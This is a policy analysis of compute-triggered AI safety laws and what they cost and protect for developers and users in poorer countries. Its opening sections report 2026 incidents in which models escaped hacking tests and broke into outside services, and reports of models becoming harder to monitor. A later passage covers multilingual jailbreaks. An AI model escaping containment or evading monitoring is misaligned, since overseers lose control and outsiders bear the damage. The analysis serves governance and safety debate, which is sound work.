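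Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, the official thought the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

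Scannell is probably right about the tests themselves. Article 2(8) does not protect "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and the escapes were unplanned. The Commission has a stronger case where the model was already on sale, because the exclusion ends when a model reaches the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI was already selling it in Europe, the exclusion would not cover tests on it.

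The harder case is a research model that OpenAI used only internally. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report gave this model the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. To apply the AI Act to this model, the Commission needs a court to accept that testing ends when a model escapes. That reading is reasonable as policy, but Article 2(8) does not limit the exclusion to tests that stay contained.

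According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May. OpenAI's models had left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes free software for the Ruby programming language.

### What the Commission has asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the Act's Scientific Panel in October that the questions covered, among other subjects, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The European Commission had called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control of models.

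OpenAI and Anthropic had both volunteered documents about their incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. A follow-up in November covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

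On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Because this argument relies on the lifecycle duties, the Commission would not have to show that an escaped model had been put on the market. It would still have to explain how those duties could bind a company before it released the model.

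An investigation would not lead quickly to a fine. The procedural rules have been in force since August. They let a company see the case file and answer preliminary findings in writing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### Who benefits from the exclusion

Any developer can rely on Article 2(8), but most gain little from it. A start-up training at 10^24 FLOP would have no systemic-risk duties even without the exclusion, unless the Commission designated its model. At most, the exclusion lets it postpone some paperwork until release. The exclusion is useful to developers above 10^25 FLOP, of which there were about a dozen in mid-2025, and most useful to those with the most capable unreleased models.

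Suppose two companies each train a model at 10^26 FLOP. The first tests its model for a month and releases it. From then on, it must be able to show the Commission its risk assessment and must report serious incidents. The second keeps its model for a year to help its engineers build the next one. It may have no obligations to the Commission that year, even if its model is the stronger of the two and has access to the company's own computers. Keeping a dangerous model away from the public is often safer, so the law should not discourage it. But the second company's model still needs guarding, and no outsider can check how well the company guards it, even as its research advantage grows.

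When a test goes wrong, part of the cost falls on outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, had to investigate a break-in it had no part in planning. Outsiders may struggle to recover their losses. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will.

### Small laboratories and safety research

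Defenders of the exclusion can reply that duties during development would burden small laboratories and safety researchers. A laboratory may train many experimental versions of each model it releases. If ten versions each required the roughly €1 million of compliance work that The Future Society estimated, the laboratory would pay about €10 million to release one model.

Most of this objection does not apply if the rules have a compute threshold. A laboratory that can afford ten runs of 10^25 FLOP is not small, and compliance work would add only 5% to 10% to the cost of each run. Safety researchers outside the large companies mostly study small models or modify existing ones. The team that removed Llama 2's safeguards, for example, used only about 10^20 FLOP. The duties would apply to these researchers only if a legislature imposed them regardless of how much compute was used.

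The objection is more serious for safety work inside the large companies. The tests that escaped were measuring how well models hack, which regulators want to know. If a company needs permission for each test, or expects a fine after each mishap, it may run fewer tests and learn less about its models. Rules on containment would avoid much of this problem. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict models' internet access until a company had fixed its safety problems. The company could then test as often as it liked within a closed network.

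### California's proposals for oversight during training

Under California's November report, independent testing would begin during training, which would end the special treatment of work before release. Governor Newsom also wants companies to have externally verified containment procedures and the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A model could do that without ever being released, so a law that applies only from release would come too late. Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work under two recent laws that would help supply the testers: SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors.

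AB 1, which also lowers the compute threshold, would put evaluators inside companies, where they could see a model before any customer did. According to Mowshowitz, it would also count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Its companion, SB 27, goes further: it would limit the share of compute developers use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and impose a delay before they can use a new model in that research. The delay would be hardest on the companies that now gain most from the exclusion, because they have the strongest unreleased models to use in research.

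Mowshowitz expects the main restrictions in both bills to affect only frontier laboratories. Even among those, a proportional limit could burden the smaller ones more. If developers could use at most half of their compute for research, a company with 500,000 chips that uses 300,000 to serve customers would already comply, because it uses only 40% for research. A laboratory with 20,000 chips and no customers uses them all for research and would have to cut that use by half. Exempting laboratories with little revenue would remove that burden, but it would also let a company like Safe Superintelligence use all its compute for research. Applying the limit only above a set number of chips would exempt the small laboratory and still cover a rich one with no sales.

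## What the rules cost developers and users in poorer countries

No developer in a poorer country, meaning a low- or middle-income country other than China, appears to have trained a model close to 10^25 FLOP, so the American and South Korean safety duties and the EU's upper tier cost these developers nothing directly. The team behind Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America, planned its training run around 128 chips, while a laboratory with 20,000 would be small among the companies that California's new bills target. The EU's lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, does cover a few models from poorer countries.

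### Training compute of models from poorer countries

In early 2026 the Indian start-up Sarvam AI released two models it had trained from scratch on computers provided by the government's IndiaAI Mission. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports 12 trillion training tokens for the 105B model and 16 trillion for the 30B model. Each model uses only some of its parameters for any one token, so the estimate of training compute counts only those active parameters. The 105B model has 10.3 billion of them, according to its model card, *Sarvam-105B*.

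Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinates Latam-GPT. Chile is a high-income country, but most of Latin America is middle-income. InkubaLM, from the South African company Lelapa AI, is one of the few models trained from scratch for African languages. The training compute estimates are again six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compared with 10^23 | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
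|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10^23 | 7.4 times | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| Sarvam 30B (India) | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 | 2.3 times | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Latam-GPT (Latin America) | 70 billion | 0.3 trillion, added to a Llama model | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.3 times | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| InkubaLM (South Africa) | 0.4 billion | 2.4 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 1/17,000 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

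The Sarvam figures leave out reinforcement learning and the compute used to generate synthetic data. Those stages would have to use over twelve times as much compute as the main run to take Sarvam 105B past 10^25.

Many regional models are too small to reach any of the compute thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Introducing GAIA, a Brazilian Portuguese Gemma 3 model* describes a Brazilian project that further trained a Google model with about 4 billion parameters. A model of that size would have to train on about 4 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 operations, about fourteen times as many tokens as Latam-GPT used.

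The project page *LATAM GPT* describes a model "built entirely in the region". But *Latam GPT* (Florez, 2026), a slide deck by the head of the model's pre-training, describes continued training of a Llama model that Meta had already trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta's run took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the same formula, and Latam-GPT added about 2% to that. Under European law, the Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, so CENIA would have no provider duties for Latam-GPT.

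CENIA would have had duties if it had trained the model from scratch, which would have taken 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Florez priced that option at $1.2 million, against $360,000 for continued training. CENIA could also have become a provider if Meta had kept its training figures secret, because Latam-GPT is nearly four times above the Commission's fallback threshold. The open-source exemption would probably not have helped, because CENIA has to pass on Llama's licence, which fails the Commission's test.

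### Sarvam 105B under the EU's rules

Sarvam 105B generates text and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, so the European Commission would normally treat it as a general-purpose AI model. Sarvam has duties under the EU rules only if it has also placed the model on the EU market. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market when it is first made available there through downloads, APIs or cloud services, even by a company based elsewhere. Anyone in the EU can download the weights from Hugging Face, so Sarvam has probably met this condition even if it has no European customers. If it offered the model only in India, it would have no duties under the EU rules, however much compute it had used.

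Sarvam's duties depend on how it releases the model. If it kept the weights private and sold access in Europe, it would need the copyright policy, the training summary and both sets of documentation, and it would have to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before the release.

*Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General Purpose AI Models* explains that the representative must check the developer's documentation, keep copies for ten years and answer the AI Office's requests. If the representative suspects that the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Sarvam would therefore be paying a firm that might have to report it. There seems to be no published survey of what such firms charge.

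Sarvam released the model under Apache 2.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), and published the weights. The model is far below 10^25 FLOP, so the open-source exemption should apply. The exemption removes the requirements to prepare both sets of documentation and to appoint a representative. Sarvam also sells access through an API, but customers can get the same weights for free, so the paid service looks like one of the optional extras that the Commission allows.

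Sarvam must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The copyright policy is probably the harder duty, because Sarvam has to identify and respect reservations of rights under EU law even though it trained the model in India. Sarvam's announcement describes the training data in one sentence (code, web data, specialised texts, mathematics and multilingual text), which is probably not "sufficiently detailed" for the summary.

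Nobody has published the cost of these two tasks for a developer of this size. The Future Society's figure of €360,000 is a rough upper limit for a closed release. Renting the chips for Sarvam 105B's main run would cost about $1.5 million, so the paperwork could add about a quarter to that. An Indian company that wants to sell its model in Europe thus faces a proportionally high cost, which it can mostly avoid by giving the model away.

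Sarvam could also exclude European use of its model. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, if a supplier outside the EU clearly does this, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead. Sarvam would need a different licence, because Apache 2.0 lets anyone use the model anywhere. But for a company that specialises in 22 Indian languages, losing European customers might cost less than the paperwork.

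### Prices, features and open releases

Nobody has measured whether compute-triggered safety rules raise the price of AI in poorer countries. A rough calculation suggests that the effect is too small to notice. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year and spends $20 million complying with all five laws, far more than the published estimates imply. If it passed the whole cost on to customers, prices would rise by 0.1%, or two cents on a $20 monthly subscription. The subscription price is a much bigger obstacle, at nearly a tenth of average monthly income per person in India. Prices could rise by more if the rules drove out competitors, but there is no evidence yet that a compute threshold has done so.

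The laws could also delay new models or features. None of the five requires government approval before release, so any delay would come from testing and paperwork. No study seems to have compared release dates in poorer countries before and after the laws took effect.

The clearest case of withheld access in 2026 came from export controls. CSIS reports that on 12 June the US government issued a directive blocking people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The directive was a response to Mythos's capabilities, not to a compute threshold, after the model alarmed officials by finding thousands of software vulnerabilities. It affected a bank in Frankfurt as much as one in Nairobi. CSIS's analysis ends that month, so it does not show how long the block lasted. For a company that had built a product on Fable, losing access overnight would cost far more than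 any compliance charge included in the price.

A fall in open-weight releases would hurt developers in poorer countries more than a small price rise would. Chile's CENIA built Latam-GPT from Meta's Llama, and GAIA started from Google's Gemma. Sarvam's previous model started from Mistral Small, according to Artificial Analysis. Renting the chips to reproduce the Llama training run that CENIA built on would cost about $13 million, while IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* puts the project's funding at $550,000. Without a free model to start from, CENIA could have trained only a far weaker one.

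The thresholds seem unlikely to cause that loss soon. All three starting models are probably below 10^25, so neither the EU's upper tier nor the proposed American threshold at that level would cover them. There is no documented case of a developer closing a model because of a compute threshold. The risk will grow if the free models that regional developers rely on pass 10^25, where the European exemption ends.

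### Checks on people who rent computing power

A safety law could also make cloud companies investigate customers who rent enough chips for a large training run. CSIS notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have placed duties on compute providers, but none of the five laws in the comparison places such duties on them. The customer checks that matter for poorer countries come from American security and export policy.

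In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal carried out part of President Biden's 2023 executive order. The department had not finalised it when President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The reporting duty would hardly have affected developers in poorer countries, because the order's threshold was 10^26 FLOP. Latam-GPT, for example, was trained on Amazon's cloud with about 1/800 of that. But the identity checks would have applied to small customers too, and a start-up in a country with poor company records might have struggled to prove who owned it. Banks responded to anti-money-laundering rules partly by dropping customers in poor countries instead of paying to check them, and cloud companies could have done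 the same. This is an analogy, and nobody can test it because the identity-check rule never took effect.

Checks that start only near a compute threshold would avoid most of this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which a cloud company counts each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data. If the first warning came at a tenth of 10^26 FLOP, a customer would reach it after about 8 million hours on H100 chips. Latam-GPT's training run needed about 100,000. Ansari points out that a customer can avoid the warnings by splitting its work among several providers or countries. A well-funded customer with something to hide could do that more easily than a university.

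The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 would have gone much further, capping the number of advanced chips that most countries, including India and Brazil, could import and requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The rule was never enforced, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop it. The caps would probably have mattered little to a project like Latam-GPT, because small orders did not count toward them, but they could have limited a national programme that wanted tens of thousands of chips.

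A US Commerce Department rule has applied since 19 November 2026. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing chip controls (BIS 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two changes that affect poorer countries. Data centres need a licence for advanced chips if they use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, all middle-income countries except Singapore. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this second requirement, subject to reporting.

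The remote-access part has its own numerical trigger. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) gives it as 12 million in combined "total processing performance" (an export-control measure of chip speed), or about 760 H100s. Running all year at 35% utilisation, those chips would perform about 8 × 10^24 operations. The trigger is based on the capacity a customer can use, so it applies whether the customer trains a model or answers queries with one.

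A data centre in Johor therefore has to find out who ultimately owns its larger customers. A Malaysian start-up with Malaysian owners should pass the check easily, but one with a Chinese parent may be unable to rent computing power above the trigger. The five-country licence requirement matters more to everyone else. A Brazilian university that wants its own cluster now needs its supplier to get a licence, while an American cloud company can install the same chips in Brazil without one.

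The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) forecasts higher costs for Thai data centres and an advantage for American cloud firms. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, predicted that the rule would reduce demand for AI computing in south-east Asia's data centres. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

The US government has reasons for the restrictions. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. But the restrictions also burden buyers who smuggled nothing. That burden results from the rivalry between the United States and China, so critics of safety rules should not count it against laws like SB 53.

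### Thresholds and copied rules in poorer countries

No poorer country appears to have adopted a compute threshold for safety duties. Vietnam, Brazil, India and Kazakhstan have written or debated AI rules, but none seems to have proposed such a threshold. The Indian government's November 2025 guidelines rely on existing law and voluntary measures. Kazakhstan's AI law, also from November 2025, sorts systems by risk, as does the bill Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024.

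Digital Watch's *Vietnam AI Law establishes comprehensive risk based governance framework* finds that Vietnam's law closely mirrors the EU's, but Vietnam did not copy the compute-based part. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts systems into high, medium and low risk by their effect on people, their field of use and how many people they reach. A decree in force since May 2026 confirms that this classification covers a model only when it is part of a specific system, according to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*.

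The case for copying the EU is that the text is ready, foreign companies already comply with it, and local firms that export to Europe must follow it anyway. The main objection is that the rules need officials to run them. In Vietnam, providers classify their own systems and notify the science ministry of those with medium or high risk. Officials must then regularly inspect the high-risk systems, supervise the bodies that certify them and handle incident reports. The Shiv's *Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* points out that the law sets no reporting deadlines, leaves unclear how bad an incident must be to count as serious, and doesn't specify who investigates. The government can fill these gaps by decree, but it must also budget for inspectors.

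Companies also face new fixed costs in each country that copies the rules. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam, and those whose systems require certification need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. An Indian start-up selling a diagnostic tool in ten countries with such laws would need ten contact points, while Google already has offices in many of them. Vietnam subsidises conformity assessments for its own small firms and gives them free templates and training, which moves some of the cost to taxpayers.

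A compute threshold would give a small regulator far less work than checking risk dossiers from every local company. If 400 companies file each year and an official takes two weeks to check each dossier, that is 800 weeks of work, enough for about 17 full-time officials. At the same pace, one official could check the safety documents of a dozen developers above 10^25 FLOP in about half a year. These developers already write most of the documents for the EU or California, and local firms would pay nothing.

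Enforcement is difficult because a developer with no staff or assets in the country can ignore a fine or withdraw its service. Brazil and India have enough users to make withdrawal expensive, but most poorer countries don't. A training-compute threshold would also do nothing about a badly designed loan-scoring system, which is closer to what Vietnam's law is meant to address.

### The cost of getting chips

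A shortage of computing power holds back developers in poorer countries far more than safety rules do. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, shares the remaining 18%. At the end of 2025 five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, counts only 32 countries with data centres for advanced AI work. More than 150 countries have none, and there are almost none in Africa and South America.

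A country can host data centres that its own developers don't control. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate activities on a country's territory from those of companies based there. Vietnam hosts four of the positions they track in the AI supply chain, but Vietnamese companies are linked to only one. The November export rule could widen this kind of gap in Thailand and Brazil because it makes installing chips there easier for American companies than for local ones.

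Cheap electricity does less to attract computing work than many governments hope. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper (Lokshin 2026), models trade in AI computing among 85 countries. Chips make up most of the cost and sell at world prices, so production costs differ by only 12% to 20% between countries. Modest problems with regulation, finance or buyers' trust can cancel a country's cost advantage. Lokshin concludes that stable rules and enforceable data protection matter more than cheap power. This is also a reason for governments not to pass AI laws they cannot enforce.

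These differences are small as percentages but large compared with the cost of compliance. If licensing delays raised the rental price of chips in Thailand by 10%, a training run the size of Sarvam 105B's would cost about $150,000 more there. That is more than The Future Society's estimate for an outside safety evaluation of a slightly larger model. None of the five laws would require such an evaluation.

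## How far the rules protect people in poorer countries

Compute-triggered safety laws might add two cents to a $20 monthly subscription in Nairobi or Dhaka, so even modest protection would be good value for people there. How much protection they get depends on whose injuries and losses the laws count, and on whether safety work done for EU or California regulators improves the models that people use elsewhere.

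### Whose harm counts

The EU AI Act focuses on effects within the EU. Its first article, in AGORA's copy, aims to protect against the harmful effects of AI systems "in the Union". The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, ties systemic risk to a "significant impact on the Union market". Article 55, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), accordingly requires providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level".

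The Act's wording makes little difference for the worst dangers, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen in Lagos can do the same in Lyon. It matters for dangers that exist mainly outside Europe. For example, mobile-money services carry a large share of everyday payments in Kenya and almost none in Germany, so a provider that never checked whether its model could help thieves break into such a service would probably not have breached the Act.

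The EU's rule on incidents may reach further. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious harm to property or the environment, without specifying where the harm must happen. A provider might therefore have to report a death in Accra, though a court could use the Act's stated purpose to limit the rule to Europe. Violations of fundamental rights count only if they breach obligations under EU law, so a violation of a Ghanaian's rights under Ghana's constitution would not count under that clause.

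The American state laws look broader. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to those in California and New York. None of the three mentions where the victims live, so a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to 51 deaths counts equally in Dhaka and San Diego. American courts often presume that a state's law doesn't apply outside the state, but these laws regulate the assessments and reports that developers prepare, mostly in the United States. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, a limit that MultiState notes is missing from California's law. That limit applies to the model rather than the victims, and almost any model sold worldwide would be available in New York.

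The property test favours rich places. Suppose a cyberattack ruins the equipment of 2,000 clinics. If each clinic loses $1 million, the damage is $2 billion, which is above the $1 billion threshold. If each loses $200,000 because its equipment is older and cheaper, the damage is $400 million, which is below the threshold, although just as many patients lose care. All three states also exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not assess the danger to foreigners from an American military operation that is lawful under American law.

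South Korea's act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, but it has no similar clause for people in other countries harmed by a Korean model.

### Where incident reports go

| Law | Whose harm can trigger a report | Who receives the report | Who else may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Deaths and injuries, with no location stated; rights only under EU law | The Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities in the EU | Foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement with the EU |
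| California | Anyone's | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| New York | Anyone's, if the model has a link to the state | An office in the Department of Financial Services | "Other governmental entities" |
| Illinois | Anyone's | State emergency agency and attorney general | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |

No law in the table requires anyone to inform the country where the harm happened. New York's wording would allow its office to send a report to Kenya's government, but the office can choose whether to do so. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements. A poorer country could ask for such an agreement at little cost.

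If criminals used a frontier model to shut down a hospital network in Nairobi and three patients died, the incident would probably not be reportable in California, because the criminals stayed in control of the model and three deaths are far below the 50 in the definition of catastrophic risk. The same would be true of a hospital in Fresno. In the EU, the deaths could count as a serious incident, and the voluntary code would give the provider ten days to tell the AI Office. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the standard form for such reports to November 2025. Kenya's authorities would learn of the report only if the Commission or the company chose to tell them.

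If the model had escaped its user's control and then caused the deaths, the developer would have to report this to California within 15 days of discovering it, wherever the hospital was. Discovery is likely to be slower abroad, where a developer has fewer staff and customers. Two provisions of Californian law partly address this. The state's reporting channel is open to "a member of the public", and AGORA's text of the statute sets no residence requirement, so the hospital could file a report itself. Officials don't have to review it, however. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, "including any law enforcement agency or public safety agency with jurisdiction". A developer could reasonably take that phrase, which New York and Illinois also use, to include the Kenyan police.

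The public will get a yearly summary with names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These summaries may help foreign regulators learn which kinds of accident happen, but they will come too late to help a hospital under attack. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders, but most of these governments currently have no right to any.

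### Protection that travels with the model

A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. If tests for California's framework lead it to filter dangerous material out of the training data, or to block requests for help with weapons, a user in Jakarta gets the same model as a user in San Jose. Protecting one more country costs almost nothing, and people in Jakarta benefit even if they never subscribe, because the model is less useful to attackers elsewhere.

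Any country's ministries can read the safety frameworks and summaries of risk tests that developers publish. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires those summaries in machine-readable form, which would let a small regulator compare developers with software. But developers may black out passages to protect their trade secrets, their own security, public safety or the national security of the United States. A regulator in Ghana can't read the full version, though the auditors that Illinois will require can.

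Fines and orders under these rules are domestic. In California, only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the New York State Senate's text rules out private lawsuits under that state's act, so a family bereaved abroad would need another legal basis for a claim. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only in the EU market. It can also ask for mitigation if its own evaluation has raised serious concern about a risk at Union level. A company could withdraw a model from the EU and keep selling it in Ghana. If it repaired the model instead, Ghana would probably get the repair too, because maintaining a separate, unrepaired version costs money. People in poorer countries are therefore likely to gain more when European regulators ask for a repair than when they ask for a withdrawal.

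### Safeguards in other languages

A safeguard that works in English may work less well in Bengali. Developers mostly use English examples to train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this training seems to carry over to other languages less reliably than a model's general knowledge does. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 with the same harmful questions in several languages. Harmful answers were about three times as likely in languages with little digital text, such as Bengali and Swahili, as in languages with a lot of it.

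*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a 2025 test that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led with partners including Kenya. The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, among them Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay and Farsi. The effectiveness of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers. A developer relying on automatic grading could therefore miss a failure in Telugu that a Telugu speaker would notice.

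Developers have since replaced all the models in both tests, so the results are better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is now. The American state laws do little to close the gap. They require developers to list the languages their models support, but not to test their safeguards in each one.

Few other changes to these laws would help people in poorer countries as much as a duty to test models in more languages, and it would cost the largest companies little. If testing in one more language cost €50,000, including native speakers to check the grading, twenty languages would cost €1 million per model. That would add about 70% to The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs for a model at 10^26 FLOP, but well under 1% to the cost of a $200 million training run. A small developer would find the same cost much harder to bear, so legislators would do better to attach the duty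 to the upper tier.

### Developers outside the EU and the United States

Many developers and firms in poorer countries use Chinese open-weight models, so they depend on the developers whom Western regulators find hardest to reach. On paper, Western rules apply widely to foreign developers. Offering a model as a free download in the EU can bring a Chinese developer under the AI Act, as it probably did Sarvam, if the developer supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. California's SB 53 has no clause limiting it to developers based in the state, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, told legislators that it applies to anyone doing business there. New York goes further by forbidding a large frontier developer to deploy a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. If the company is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it.

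In practice, the strength of each claim depends on what the developer would lose by ignoring it. A Chinese company with paying customers in Europe stands to lose them, while one that only publishes weights has little to lose. New York can charge $1,000 a day for a missing statement, which comes to $365,000 a year if the state can collect it. Pressure on intermediaries such as app stores, cloud companies and payment processors may be the most useful. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek over its handling of personal data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the weights of its models stayed online for anyone to download.

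China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to meet safety and content standards for services they offer to the public in mainland China. The measures don't apply to services offered only abroad, so they don't protect people in other countries who use those services.

Once a firm in Dakar has downloaded a model, neither the EU nor China can switch it off, but Senegal's government can still regulate the firm. Rules for whoever deploys a model, like Vietnam's, are more effective here than a compute threshold. They can hold a bank responsible for the chatbot it runs on a Chinese model, but they do nothing about a criminal who runs the same model on a rented server. A small regulator can use other governments' test results for free, such as the American evaluation in which DeepSeek's models complied with most malicious requests. Those tests don't require the developer's cooperation,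 because anyone can download and examine the model.

### Whether strict rules move dangerous work elsewhere

Some opponents of AI safety rules predict that if California and the EU are strict, the riskiest work will move to places with no rules, perhaps to poorer countries with no capacity to supervise it. Climate economists call this kind of shift leakage, as when a carbon tax in one country causes a steelworks to move to another.

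So far, no frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters or research because of a compute threshold. The dozen or so developers that had trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 were in the United States and China, apart from Mistral in France. Several of the leading ones have their headquarters in California, the first American state to regulate them.

The laws mostly apply based on where a model is sold, not where it is developed. A company that moved its laboratory to Mauritius would have the same duties under EU law for every model it sold in the EU. xAI trains its models in Tennessee but still has duties under California law.

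Moving a training run to avoid the rules would also save too little to be worthwhile. The Future Society's list of compliance work comes to about €1.4 million, while the 12% to 20% difference in computing costs that Lokshin found between countries comes to $24 million to $40 million on a $200 million run. Chips, electricity and export licences will therefore decide where a run takes place. For now, American licensing makes it harder for many poorer countries to host one.

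A company that dislikes a rule is more likely to withhold its product from the strict market than to move its staff. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, though the main dispute was over privacy law. Users elsewhere still got the models. If European rules made American models slower to arrive or more expensive, some firms would switch to Chinese open models, and activity would shift even if no laboratory relocated.

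The leakage argument would become stronger if legislators adopted much heavier rules. For example, California's SB 27 would delay the use of new models in AI research, and a delay of months could cost a leading company far more than €1.4 million. A laboratory that sells nothing can escape a market-based law, so one with a wealthy sponsor might prefer a country that would not regulate it. It would still need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and the United States controls the export of most of them.

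### Proposals for sharing the burden

CSIS found that much the same people and companies were behind the American, European and voluntary frameworks, and described voices from the Global South as "conspicuously absent". Several proposals would give poorer countries a larger role without imposing costs they can't afford.

One proposal borrows the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities from climate law. The 1992 Rio Declaration holds that all states share a duty to protect the environment, but that rich states owe more because they did more of the damage and can better afford to repair it. Applied to AI, states with frontier developers would pay for testing, including in other languages, share incident reports and help to fund regulators elsewhere. Poorer states would report incidents and agree not to host developers that move to avoid the rules.

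Climate policy also shows how exempting a list of countries can fail. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits only for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it, in part because China and India had no limits, and China later became the largest emitter. A similar list for AI would exempt DeepSeek and Moonshot if it again classed China as a developing country. Assigning duties by training compute avoids this problem because it would put China's largest developers in the same group as America's, while India's Sarvam, at under 1% of the American threshold, would have lighter duties. Existing thresholds sort developers this way, but they don't oblige any country to pay for another's protection.

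Joint testing is a more modest measure and is already under way. Nine countries and the EU founded a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and Kenya was the only founding member from a poorer country. Kenya gets a share of methods and results that it could hardly fund alone. It does not get early access to the strongest models, because companies grant that in separate deals. CSIS lists such agreements between the American testing body and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A rule that one member must choose the language or threat for each joint test would place little burden on those companies and would let Kenya request tests involving mobile money.

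### Treaties that cap training compute

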